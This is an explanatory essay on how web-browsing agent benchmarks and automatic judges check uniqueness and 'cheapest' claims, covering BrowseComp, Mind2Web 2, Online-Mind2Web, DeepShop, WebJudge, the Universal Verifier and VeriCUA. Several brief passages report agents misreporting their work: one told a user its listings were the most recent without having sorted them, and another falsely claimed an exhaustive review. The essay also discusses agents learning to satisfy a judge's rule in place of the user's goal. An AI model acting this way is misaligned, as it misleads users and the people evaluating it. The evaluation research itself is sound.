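
The two checks give different results when a question has a second valid answer. If another novel also meets all four conditions, an agent that returns it satisfies the question but doesn't match the answer key.

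### "Which novel" means "the only novel"

A question with a single recorded answer carries a uniqueness claim. In the earlier notation, where $C(x)$ means that $x$ meets the conditions and $R$ is the range searched, the key is right only if

$$C(a) \quad\text{and, for all } x \text{ in } R \text{ with } x \neq a,\ C(x) \text{ is false}.$$

The four pages about *The Ninth Ferry* establish $C(a)$ but contain nothing about the other 39,999 novels. Any unread novel might be a second match, so the adversary argument applies here too. In the worst case, proving that an answer is the only one takes as much reading as proving that a price is the lowest.

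Checking that no other answer fits can also take longer than finding the answer. The solver with the list of 800 novels stops on reaching *The Ninth Ferry*, after about 420 readings on average. Confirming that no other novel fits requires going through the whole list, which takes about 840 readings, and even that is not enough if the list may be incomplete.

Question writers don't do this work. They rely on a second match being unlikely, as in the example, where the chance is 5%. That figure assumes the conditions are unrelated. Suppose a small press that soon went bankrupt specialised in island stories and published a quarter of the island novels by nurses. The last condition then removes three-quarters of the remaining novels instead of 95%, and the chance of a second match rises from 5% to about 22%. A writer who has never heard of the press has no reason to suspect this.

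A writer can't build a "cheapest" question backwards from a known fact in this way. Adding conditions until only one laptop fits would make the word "cheapest" redundant. If several laptops still fit, someone has to compare their prices, however many clues the question gives about the cheapest one.

Mistakes about uniqueness also do less harm than mistakes about price. If a benchmark writer overlooks a second valid answer, an agent that finds it is wrongly marked incorrect, but no agent gets credit for a wrong answer. A verifier that overlooks a cheaper laptop produces a false positive, because it accepts a laptop that isn't the cheapest.

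### Searching for rival answers

Some benchmark designers test whether an answer is unique by trying to find a second one. Ten writers, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, wrote 480 questions for Zhou, Leon and colleagues. They tried three sets of keywords on each of three search engines and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. Other writers then tried to answer the questions with a search engine in ten minutes. The team removed 76 questions that proved easy, leaving 404.

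Next, the researchers ran several of the best-performing AI systems on those 404 questions, including OpenAI's research agent, Perplexity and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People checked whether any answer other than the recorded one also met all the conditions, and rejected the question if one did. This removed 115 questions (28%), leaving 289 in the finished benchmark.

The 28% is probably the best available evidence of how unreliably writers judge whether their own questions have only one answer. These writers were educated, chose their own topics, and were told to combine conditions so that only one answer would fit. But a writer who knows the intended answer looks for facts about it, and can easily miss other things that share those facts.

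*LiveBrowseComp* describes a larger search. Four models with search tools each attempt every question eight times, for a total of 32 attempts per question. Three people independently check every candidate answer against every condition, and a fourth compares their verdicts. The worked example asks for a film about diaspora and the search for home, whose director also plays the lead. Two companies produced it, and the name of one alludes to a budgeting method from the 1970s. The recorded answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film from 2026. The checkers must also look up each rival answer, and the sample list includes "The Diaspora Project", "Zero Based" and "Homecoming". If any rival meets all the conditions, the team discards the question.

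The team accepts that the test may remove some good questions and still cannot guarantee that each remaining question has only one correct answer. Another answer may exist, just as a cheaper laptop may exist even when a challenger reports finding none.

The 32 attempts may amount to far fewer than 32 independent searches. If a second valid answer exists and each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it, 32 independent attempts would all miss it about 19% of the time. But if each model's eight attempts always end at the same answer, there are in effect only four attempts, and they would all miss it about 81% of the time. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

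The difficulty of the questions makes this worse. The four models that generate the rivals scored between 28.0% and 38.3% on the finished benchmark, so a typical attempt fails to find even the recorded answer. A second valid answer meets the same conditions and may be just as hard to find. How often the attempts find the recorded answer is therefore a rough test of the search. If 20 of the 32 attempts found it and none found a valid rival, there probably isn't a rival that is equally easy to find. If none of the 32 found it, the absence of a rival is very weak evidence that none exists.

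Checkers can make mistakes too. If a rival answer meets a condition that no surviving page mentions, a checker will probably reject it. LiveBrowseComp's sample paperwork includes a similar problem with a recorded answer, where one of the three checkers fails a question because a cited page has disappeared, and a fourth has to decide.

Dates help keep a question's answer unique over time. No new first novel can appear in the 1990s, but a question about novels from any year could gain a second answer next year. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a Korean benchmark of the same type, requires each question to have a single answer that doesn't change over time. Of its 300 verified questions, 140 ask for an answer that meets several independent conditions, as the novel question does. The other 160 are chains, in which the answer to one step supplies the clue for the next. An ambiguity early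 in a chain can lead an agent to a different final answer even if its reasoning is correct throughout.

### Guessing first and confirming afterwards

The short check helps agents as well as benchmark designers. If an agent can recall ten novels that might fit the clues, it can test them all by opening at most 40 pages, about a tenth of the 420 readings that the systematic search takes. This is fine for a user, who only needs the correct title, but it is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure searching, because the agent can find the answer by recalling candidates instead of searching for them.

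*LiveBrowseComp* reports three tests of how often agents work like this. In the first, the researchers gave each model four attempts at every question without tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one attempt, by far the highest figure. Five other models in the next test managed between 19.7% and 25.5% without tools. Broad knowledge of films, people and institutions may be enough to do this, even if a model never saw the questions in training.

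The researchers then took Chen and colleagues' document library, deleted every document that supported a correct answer, and gave the models a tool to search the rest. The remaining documents were irrelevant or misleading. The average score across six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the search tool, even though the models could still answer from memory. A question again counted as solved if one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

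The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning before it appeared in any retrieved document. This share exceeded 60% in the later rounds of a search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

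The researchers conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm what they already suspect. The tests without tools and the analysis of queries support this well. The fall to 6.2% is harder to interpret. Without tools, the models were told to commit to a candidate that fit most clues and to guess when uncertain, whereas the search instructions told most models to investigate rigorously and cross-check. That difference may explain some of the fall. The library also contained documents that Chen and colleagues had collected to distract agents, so some models may have replaced a correct guess with a well-documented wrong answer.

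The researchers think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support for it. That is good advice for a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer, but a user might prefer an agent that drops an unsupported answer or at least labels it a guess.

### Questions about the last 90 days

To make models' memory less useful, LiveBrowseComp uses 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six continuously updated databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sport and earthquakes. LiveBrowseComp excluded events that had attracted wide attention, since models can pick these up quickly from later training. For news alone, this and other filters cut about 459,000 articles to about 1,000. It kept a question only if three people each tried and failed to solve it within 30 minutes.

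Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the detailed results range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. Nine of the eleven models lost 27 points or more.

Harder questions would also lower scores, so the team tested a separate group of people on both sets. Participants had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, and they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. These similar scores make it likely that much of the models' drop comes from being unable to rely on prior knowledge. Other causes are possible, such as recent and obscure facts appearing on fewer pages, which might hinder an agent more than a person.

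The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp but beat five models on the new questions. The correlation between scores on BrowseComp and the new questions was 0.53, compared with 0.79 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only eleven models, a few unusual results can change these correlations a lot.

The team also removed any question whose answer might change within the 90 days, giving cumulative box-office revenue, live standings and chart rankings as examples. The right answer to "Which of this month's films has earned the most?" could change between Monday and Friday, but the answer key would still contain Monday's. The judge only compares an agent's answer with the key, so it would mark an agent wrong for reporting the current leader.

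This filter excludes answers that can change, not superlatives as such. The winner of a finished league season would presumably pass, because the final table is fixed and already ranks the teams. The lowest current price of a laptop would fail, because any shop can undercut it the next day. To keep its answer key reliable, BrowseComp therefore leaves out many of the "cheapest" and "best" requests that people make.

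### What a high score measures

Agents now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the laboratories' own documents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes that model as state-of-the-art on browsing. The best score today is probably higher than 93.3%.

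Scores this high are also indirect evidence that most BrowseComp questions have only one valid answer. If many had several, a good agent would often return one that isn't in the key and be marked wrong. An agent that matches the key 93.3% of the time can have lost marks this way on at most 6.7% of the questions. This evidence is limited, because even when a question has several valid answers, agents may keep returning the recorded one because it is the best documented or because it was in the models' training data.

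A more basic criticism is that hardly anyone asks questions like these. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of longer research tasks on live websites, describes fixed single answers as a common compromise that makes automatic grading feasible. It argues that BrowseComp avoids grading complex, changing answers but, as a result, departs systematically from what users ask. The paper's example of an everyday request is to choose several pieces of furniture from IKEA's website within a budget. That request has no single right answer, and the products on sale keep changing.

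The criticism is fair as a description. Someone trying to remember a half-forgotten novel might well ask something like the question about the nurse and the island, but they would recognise the title when they saw it. Most shoppers start from a need and don't have a particular product in mind.

A narrow test with reliable scoring can still measure something useful, namely whether an agent keeps searching when its first attempts fail. *Mind2Web 2* grants that benchmarks with fixed answers give valuable signals about some aspects of search. Results from Chen and colleagues, who gave models from 2025 the same library and search tool, offer some support. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and answered 70% correctly, and o3 made about 24 and answered 63%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made only nine or ten searches and scored between 33% and 37%. Agents that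 give up early do badly on these questions, but stronger models may both search more and reason better, so the extra searches need not explain the whole difference.

BrowseComp tests persistence only up to the first match. An agent that finds a novel meeting all four conditions can stop, because the question writer has tried to make sure that no other novel fits. A reward based on the answer key is also no higher if the agent reads the rest of the list. A high BrowseComp score is therefore good evidence that an agent can find an obscure page, but much weaker evidence that it will keep comparing options after finding an answer that looks right.

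## How Mind2Web 2 and Online-Mind2Web handle the word "cheapest" on live sites

An answer key for the cheapest wardrobe at IKEA may be wrong once IKEA changes a price. BrowseComp avoids this by asking about facts that don't change. Mind2Web 2 and Online-Mind2Web, two 2025 benchmarks from overlapping teams at Ohio State University and elsewhere, send agents to live websites, so they have to grade most answers without a permanent key. Mind2Web 2 compares each statement in an answer with the page the agent cites for it, and it excludes most requests for the cheapest option. Online-Mind2Web includes such requests and checks whether the agent used the website's sort function.

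### A tree of small checks

One of the 130 tasks in *Mind2Web 2* asks for five white pieces of IKEA furniture, including a desk and a wardrobe with two doors, for $200 to $600 in total. The task writer can't record one right answer but knows in advance what every right answer must have in common, and turns this into a rubric, a tree of yes-or-no checks. The four checks for the wardrobe are whether it comes from IKEA, whether it is white, whether it has two doors, and whether the answer gives its price correctly.

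Each check at the end of a branch is a leaf, worth 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The scores then move up the tree. A node's critical children must all pass, or the node scores 0. Its non-critical children earn partial credit. If $K(v)$ is the set of critical children of a node $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of non-critical ones, the node's score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any } u \in K(v) \text{ has } s(u) < 1,\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if all } u \in K(v) \text{ have } s(u) = 1 \text{ and } |N(v)| > 0,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

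In the IKEA task, the total price is critical and the five pieces of furniture are non-critical. A list that stays within the budget and gets three of the five pieces right scores 3/5 = 0.6. One of OpenAI Operator's lists came to $1,277.97, which is over budget and so scores 0 under this formula regardless of the furniture. The four checks on the wardrobe are all critical, because a shopper who wants white has no use for a black wardrobe that meets the other three conditions. An attempt succeeds only if every leaf passes, giving the whole tree a score of 1.

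*Mind2Web 2* uses a language model to fill in the leaves in two stages. An extractor copies names, prices and links from the agent's answer and may not add anything. A verifier then uses the text and a screenshot of the cited page to decide whether the page supports the statement. A dead or irrelevant link fails. The benchmark saves a copy of each cited page before grading, so a later price change doesn't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

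Checking an answer this way takes far less browsing than producing it. The judge opens only the pages the answer cites, whereas people who attempted 30 of the tasks opened an average of 110 pages per task and as many as 375.

### The leaf for "cheapest"

Under the design rules in *Mind2Web 2*, task writers should avoid global qualifiers such as "cheapest", "list all" and "top-k" (the best three or ten, for example) unless something such as a fixed set of pages or a fixed answer makes the claim checkable. A small rubric shows why. Suppose someone asks for an IKEA wardrobe under $300, and the agent offers one for $280.

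| Leaf | Evidence | "Under $300" | "The cheapest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA sells this product | The cited product page | Needed | Needed |
| The product is a wardrobe | The cited product page | Needed | Needed |
| It costs $280, as the answer states | The cited product page | Needed | Needed |
| $280 is less than $300 | Arithmetic | Needed | Not needed |
| No other IKEA wardrobe costs less | Every other wardrobe's price | Not needed | Needed |

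The last leaf is the one that the writer can't provide, because the benchmark assumes that a single page is enough for each check.

If the rubric's writer replaced that leaf with one leaf for each rival wardrobe, a cheaper wardrobe that the agent missed would still get no leaf, because the extractor takes candidates only from the agent's answer. The number of leaves would not be a problem, since the largest rubric in the benchmark has 357. Listing all of IKEA's wardrobes before the test would amount to writing an answer key, which would soon go out of date.

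Other rules mostly exclude citing a page of wardrobes sorted by price. Task writers can't rely on search-result links that change often, or on content that appears only after clicking or scrolling, because the verifier checks a page as it first loads.

The benchmark asks for furniture within a budget. A qualifying set for $340 and one for $590 both score 1, although the difference would matter a lot to a shopper short of money.

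The exception covers superlatives about past events that are settled. One task asks for the first commit (a recorded change to a program's code) that added support for the LLaVA model to Hugging Face's transformers library. "First" makes this an optimality claim, since no earlier commit can have added that support. The task writer looked up the answer only once, since anyone is unlikely to add an earlier commit to a published history. The judge compares the agent's commit number and date with that record.

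The same task asks for all the commit's contributors, which is a completeness claim. The published script checks whether each of the first five names in the agent's answer is among five expected names. No leaf checks that the five names differ, so an answer that repeated one contributor and left out another could get full marks for the names. The script also ignores names after the fifth, so a list with extra, wrong contributors can pass.

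A stored answer can also expose a false claim that something doesn't exist. Another task asks whether the actor Chris Evans can be linked to a US president born before 1920 in at most three steps, through family or political relationships. Perplexity Pro Search replied that an extensive review had found no such link. The task writers already had a valid link, so the judge didn't need to repeat the review.

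### What the 99% accuracy covers

*Mind2Web 2* reports that its judge marks 99% of leaves correctly. A person who had not helped to build the judge re-marked 720 leaves, from 30 answers to 15 tasks, and disagreed with it on 35. A developer of the judges reviewed these disagreements and attributed 27 to the person's mistakes. Another arose because two cited pages gave different years, and the benchmark accepts a statement if at least one cited page supports it. The judge was wrong on the remaining seven. It was too strict or too lenient on three, and on four it had no access to the relevant text, which was in a collapsed section of the page.

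This is strong evidence that the judge can compare a statement with a page. The benchmark assumes that cited pages are accurate, so it doesn't test whether they are.

The judge probably marks fewer than 99% of whole answers without a mistake, because the sample had 24 leaves per answer. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate per leaf would leave about 79% of answers with all 24 leaves marked correctly. Many of these mistakes wouldn't change the verdict, since an answer that fails several checks still fails if the judge gets one of them wrong.

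The person agreed with all 15 rubrics, with minor reservations about how two of them gave partial credit. The 720 leaves came from tasks that had already passed the rule on global qualifiers, and a rubric for such a task doesn't need an open-ended leaf like "no other wardrobe costs less". The 99% is therefore no evidence that the judge could recognise the cheapest wardrobe.

The team at first kept the scripts for 120 of the 130 tasks private, partly to stop developers from using them as rewards in training. The code repository for *Mind2Web 2* has included all of them since October 2025. Training an agent on these scripts would encourage it to cite pages that support its statements, which is useful, but would not reward it for looking at a second wardrobe once the first one qualified.

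### WebJudge's three steps

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. One task is to find the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitors between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display. Another is to browse used Audis made before 2015 on the car site KBB, with an explicit instruction to sort them by lowest price.

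WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge, examines the agent's trajectory in three steps.

1. It reads the task and lists the key points, which for the monitors would be the brand, the size, the type of display and sorting by lowest price.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, keeping those that score 3 or more. Operator's attempts often produced over 100 screenshots, too many for a model to judge well all at once.
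3. It reads the task, the key points, the list of actions and the selected screenshots, and returns a verdict of success or failure.

WebJudge is not given the agent's final message, because agents often make things up in it. In one attempt to find the most recent jobs in medical health and safety, an agent told the user that its listings were the most recent, although it had never sorted them by date. OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, warns developers that including final messages leads to many false positives.

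WebJudge ignores the agent's message to the user, so it can miss a wrong recommendation. An agent could sort the monitors correctly, display the cheapest at the top of the screen, and then recommend the fifth one without WebJudge detecting the mistake. Mind2Web 2 has the opposite limitation, because its judge receives the answer but not the search that produced it.

### The sort rule

WebJudge's instructions require using the site's sort function when a task contains any of ten terms: "best", "highest", "cheapest", "latest", "most recent", "lowest", "closest", "highest-rated", "largest" and "newest". Only typing "cheapest 4K monitor" into the search box counts as a failure, because such a search cannot guarantee that every result meets the requirements.

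For "best", the rule determines both what the word means and how to check it. If a shop can sort by customer rating, the best monitor is the one with the highest rating. This makes the request precise, but a monitor with a single five-star review may then rank above one that averages 4.8 over 2,000 reviews.

Filters must match the request exactly. If a task gives a price range of $25 to $200 and the agent sets $0 to $200, the attempt fails. A correct search that finds nothing can still succeed, because the judge accepts the site's empty list as support for a "there are none" claim.

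The sort rule has one exception, which lets the agent pick the cheapest item without sorting if the current page already shows every available item. This is sensible because a person can compare six prices at a glance. The exception appears only in the instructions written for Online-Mind2Web, not in the general version of WebJudge for other benchmarks.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with human labels for six agents on all 300 tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, the two agreed on 85.7% of attempts. A smaller model trained to select screenshots raised agreement to 87.0%.

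The 99% for Mind2Web 2 is for single leaves, while the 85.7% is for whole attempts. A judge that is right on 99% of leaves can still make a mistake somewhere in a fifth of all answers, so the difference in reliability may be much smaller than the two figures suggest. *Mind2Web 2* itself compares its result with figures below 90% for judges of simpler web tasks.

The human labelers worked from the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, much as WebJudge does. If a cheaper monitor was missing from the site's list, neither the labelers nor WebJudge would have seen it. Their agreement is evidence that WebJudge evaluates trajectories much as people do, but it doesn't show how often the monitor at the top of the list was really the cheapest.

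Later results depend heavily on the judge. In April 2026, the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed scores as high as 97%, but developers had used different judges. It listed the agent Navigator at 78.7% from human evaluators and 64.7% from WebJudge, while Claude 4.5 scored lower with human evaluators (55.0%) than with WebJudge (59.3%). Browser Use, the company behind the 97% score, gives 86% to a rival that Steel.dev lists at 90.53%. The official leaderboard now ranks agents mainly by human evaluation. Careerflow, which carries out the evaluation, says in *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* that WebJudge's results differ from the human results by 6 to 10%.

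### When a sorted page is enough

The sort rule treats a sorted page as proof that an item is the cheapest. This works only if the listing is complete, the site sorts by the price the shopper pays, and the filters match the request.

A filter can hide the cheapest product when a listing is incomplete. Suppose a shop sells a 1.15 kg laptop for $690, but the seller left the weight field blank. An agent filters for laptops under 1.2 kg, sorts by price and finds one for $740 at the top. Every step is correct, so WebJudge has no grounds to fail the agent, but the filter has removed the $690 laptop because its weight is missing. The same problem occurs with the monitors if a seller leaves out the display type.

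Suppose a shop lists one wardrobe at $280 plus $49 for delivery and another at $299 with free delivery. Sorting by list price puts the first wardrobe on top, even though it costs $329 in total and the second costs $299. A judge that checks only whether the agent used the sort function will accept the first wardrobe as the cheapest.

A filter that is too narrow can hide the right answer. If the agent filters for laptops under 1 kg when the shopper asked for under 1.2 kg, the $690 laptop disappears from the results again. WebJudge requires exact filters, so it should catch this error.

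The demand is stricter than finding the cheapest item requires, because a filter that is too wide still includes every qualifying item. In one Online-Mind2Web task, Operator had to find used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012 and sort them by highest price, but it set the range to 2001 to 2012. The most expensive car from 2004 to 2012 is still the first one in that wider list dated 2004 or later. Failing Operator was fair because the task was to display the filtered list, but it would have been less fair if the user had only wanted to know which car was the most expensive.

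Even a filter that is too narrow can be harmless if it narrows only the price. WebJudge's examples of failure include filtering for less than $25 when the request is for less than $50. But if anything costs less than $25, the cheapest item is the same under both filters.

A sorted page also covers only one site, and another shop may sell a suitable laptop for less. Online-Mind2Web avoids this problem by starting each task on a specified website, and OSU NLP Group asks developers not to start from Google, so "cheapest" means "cheapest on this site". If someone names several shops, a checker can sort each shop's complete listing by the price actually paid and take the lowest price overall. But a request for the cheapest laptop anywhere online doesn't specify which shops to check.

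The rule can also fail an agent that has found the cheapest item. Suppose a shop lists 40 wardrobes over two pages, and an agent reads all 40 prices and picks the lowest without sorting. Its trajectory provides better evidence than a sorted page would, because a checker can compare the prices without trusting the shop's order. The agent still fails because it didn't sort, and the exception doesn't apply because neither page shows all 40 wardrobes. On a site that can't sort by price, reading every entry may be the only reliable method.

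Xue and colleagues don't report agreement separately for tasks with superlatives, so we don't know how often this happens. They found that filtering and sorting mistakes made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, by far the largest category. Most of these were presumably real mistakes, such as choosing the wrong range of years. Agents name a winner without sorting often enough to make a rule against it worthwhile.

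The rule would have a stronger effect in training. Xue and colleagues suggest using WebJudge as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way would probably learn to set the filters exactly and press the sort button, which is quick and good practice on an ordinary shop page. But it would get no extra reward for checking delivery charges or noticing that the filter had dropped some products, and it would lose reward for comparing products carefully by hand.

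### Sorting as a separate score in DeepShop

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores three parts of a shopping request separately, because a developer can't tell from a single verdict whether the agent chose the wrong product or searched the wrong list. The three parts are product attributes, such as brand or colour; search filters, such as a minimum customer rating or free delivery; and sorting preferences, which ask for the top product by lowest price, highest rating, newest arrival or best-seller rank.

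The team started with 50 shopping requests from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o write new ones and make them more complicated over five rounds. The final benchmark has 150 requests, 30 each for books, electronics, home goods, fashion and sports. GPT-4o also judges whether the agent satisfied each part of a request, one part at a time, using the agent's final answer and up to 15 screenshots. It skips the sorting score if the request has no sorting preference. An attempt succeeds overall only if it passes every part of the request.

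| System | Attributes (%) | Filters (%) | Sorting (%) | All parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one Google result | 7.33 | 5.97 | 4.55 | 7.33 |
| Agent-E | 12.67 | 9.70 | 3.41 | 6.67 |
| SeeAct | 52.00 | 22.39 | 20.45 | 10.67 |
| WebVoyager | 40.67 | 38.00 | 23.86 | 16.00 |
| Browser Use | 36.00 | 34.33 | 30.68 | 32.00 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.33 | 44.00 | 52.94 | 30.00 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.00 | 46.15 | 58.82 | 30.00 |

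Sorting was the weakest of the three parts for all four browsing agents, including Agent-E and Browser Use. SeeAct is the clearest example of finding the right kind of product but not the top one, since it satisfied the attributes in 52% of attempts but the sorting preference in only about 20%.

Some of the causes were mundane. Agents overlooked small sorting menus, or typed the sorting preference into the search box, which brought up irrelevant products. In one case, the software that labels the parts of a page for the agent split the sort button into two buttons.

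The two deep research systems did much better at sorting, but their scores come from a different test. They don't provide screenshots, so people graded them by hand on only 30 requests, using the first product each system recommended and checking the links on Amazon. The sorting percentages imply that only 17 of those requests included a sorting preference, and that Gemini satisfied nine and OpenAI ten. The gap of almost six percentage points between them is therefore a difference of one request.

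An agent can pass the sorting part without finding the right product. For example, if it ignores a requirement for free delivery and then sorts by price, it can pass by choosing the cheapest product from a list that includes products without free delivery. The attempt still fails overall because it fails on filters.

Lyu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with one person's on 50 attempts by WebVoyager. GPT-4o and the person agreed on sorting in 82% of cases and on the overall result in 86%. GPT-4o's instructions tell it to trust a screenshot that contradicts the agent's answer, but to believe the answer when it contains something that no screenshot shows. This second rule is a bigger weakness for "cheapest" than for colour or brand, because an agent can open one product page and report that nothing cheaper is available, and its screenshots are unlikely to contradict that claim.

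## How newer automatic judges assess an agent's search

Judges newer than DeepShop's don't simply accept an agent's claim that nothing cheaper is available. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released by Rosset and colleagues in April 2026, fails an agent for claims that no screenshot supports and sometimes for places it didn't search. Google's VeriCUA, from October 2026, looks for evidence itself. Both are good at catching an agent that ignored a better option on its own screen, but less good at catching one that missed a better option on a page nobody opened.

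### A rubric written before the trajectory

The Universal Verifier works in six main steps.

1. A language model reads the request, but not the trajectory, and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each. In early versions the model wrote and scored the rubric in one go, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The model scores the rubric from the agent's written actions alone.
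3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each. WebJudge, by contrast, picks one set of screenshots for the whole task.
4. It scores the rubric again using those screenshots, which override anything the agent said. If a criterion passed in step 2 and fails now, the agent may have made something up.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra product in the cart.
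6. It gives a process score and an outcome score.

In one typical case, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this took 65 calls to a language model.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned. If $A$ is the set of criteria that apply, it is

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}.$$

The outcome score is either yes or no, depending on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but then runs into a login wall can get a perfect process score and still fail on outcome.

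When scoring the process, the verifier separates mistakes from problems the agent can't control. The agent loses no points for a sold-out flight or a broken site, but it loses points for insufficient effort if it gives up after one failed attempt or ignores the site's filters. This is more lenient than WebJudge's sort rule, because a mistake affects the outcome score only if it affects the user's goal. An agent that read 40 wardrobe prices by hand might lose some process points and still pass on outcome.

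The most useful rule for "cheapest" claims is that the verifier fails an attempt when the agent skips evidence the claim depends on. In the paper's example, a user asks for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, and the agent checks the Central Division but never opens the Pacific Division. The verifier labels this an omission and fails the attempt because the agent may have named the right team but couldn't know that it had. But if the agent has looked everywhere and reports that a business has no online booking, the verifier accepts the conclusion.

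A gap counts as an omission only if the missing thing is "commonly known to exist". A language model can identify the conference's two divisions, but it is unlikely to identify a small shop in another city that sells a suitable laptop.

### The cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston

The paper's sample request is to book the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd. The paper gives no rubric for this request, but it gives one for finding the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop. That rubric has three points each for searching correctly, identifying the cheapest hotel and finding the coffee shop. A similar rubric for the flight would have to cover the following questions.

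| Question | Can the trajectory settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the agent search the right route and date? | Yes, from the search form or the results page |
| Did it book the flight, or stop properly for permission to pay? | Yes, from the last screenshots |
| Was this the lowest fare in the results? | Yes, if the screenshots show every result or a list sorted by price |
| Did a filter hide a cheaper flight? | Partly. A "nonstop only" filter is visible, but the flights it removed are not |
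| Did baggage or seat fees change the order? | Only if the agent opened the fee pages for the other flights too |
| Did another site or airline charge less? | No, unless the agent looked there |

The omission rule helps a little with the last question. Suppose the agent searched only Alaska Airlines' own site. The verifier's model can probably recognize that other airlines fly between the two cities, and it could fail the agent for not checking them. But it doesn't have their fares for June 3rd, so it can't determine whether the agent's answer was wrong.

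The verifier can check a results page better than a person. One task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price from low to high, and a human labeller at first trusted the result because the method looked correct. The verifier found a cheaper car in the same filtered list. WebJudge could easily miss this error because it doesn't receive the agent's final answer.

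Another task asked who has the longest last name among the members of two boy bands. The agent answered Timberlake, and the verifier pointed out that Kirkpatrick is longer. This is also an optimality claim, but the candidates are a short list of known people, so the verifier could compare them all.

### Agreement with human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of attempts by a small browsing model called Fara-7B. Microsoft experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside workers labelled another 106 on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with two people labelling each of the 106. The table compares three verifiers' outcome verdicts with those labels. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that a verifier passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it failed. The WebVoyager judge comes from an older benchmark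 and receives the screenshots and final answer, but not the list of actions.

| Verifier | Model | False positives, 140 set | False negatives, 140 set | False positives, 106 set | False negatives, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
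| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed attempt, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. Giving the older judges the same model lowers their false positives and raises their false negatives, so the model explains only part of the difference between them and the Universal Verifier.

The figure of 0.01 rests on few cases, since the published rates imply that the first set contained only 59 failed attempts. A verifier with an actual false positive rate of 5% would still pass none of 59 failed attempts about 5% of the time.

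The second set is a bit unfair to WebJudge because its competitor, the Universal Verifier, influenced the labels. Workers judged each attempt on their own, then could revise their judgment after reading the verifier's verdict. They changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, and the table uses the revised labels. The verifier failed 62% of the attempts that workers had originally labeled successful. The Porsche case suggests that many of the changes were corrections, but a confident explanation can also persuade people who were right the first time.

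For "cheapest" or "best" claims, these tests have the same limit as WebJudge's, because the labellers had only the agent's trajectory as evidence. A false positive rate of 0.01 measures how often the verifier misses failures that a person can find in the trajectory, not how often the agent's choice was the cheapest.

The same limit affects attempts to improve the verifier. The team had an AI agent repeatedly edit the verifier's instructions to increase agreement with human labels. One edit added a "superlative check" along with three other changes. Agreement fell, and the agent undid all four. It later restored the other three, after finding that the score it had compared them with was high by chance, but it never retried the superlative check, so whether the check was any good is unknown. Even a perfect check could have lowered agreement, because the test would have counted a mistake whenever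 the check caught a missed option that the labellers had also missed.

### A verifier that gathers its own evidence

VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues, can inspect the machine the agent used, if it is still available, instead of relying on the agent's screenshots. It first checks which apps, folders and databases the machine has, then writes its rubric. Each mandatory requirement must still come from the user's request. VeriCUA then chooses checks one at a time, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. An attempt succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if two separate checks show that a mandatory requirement is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

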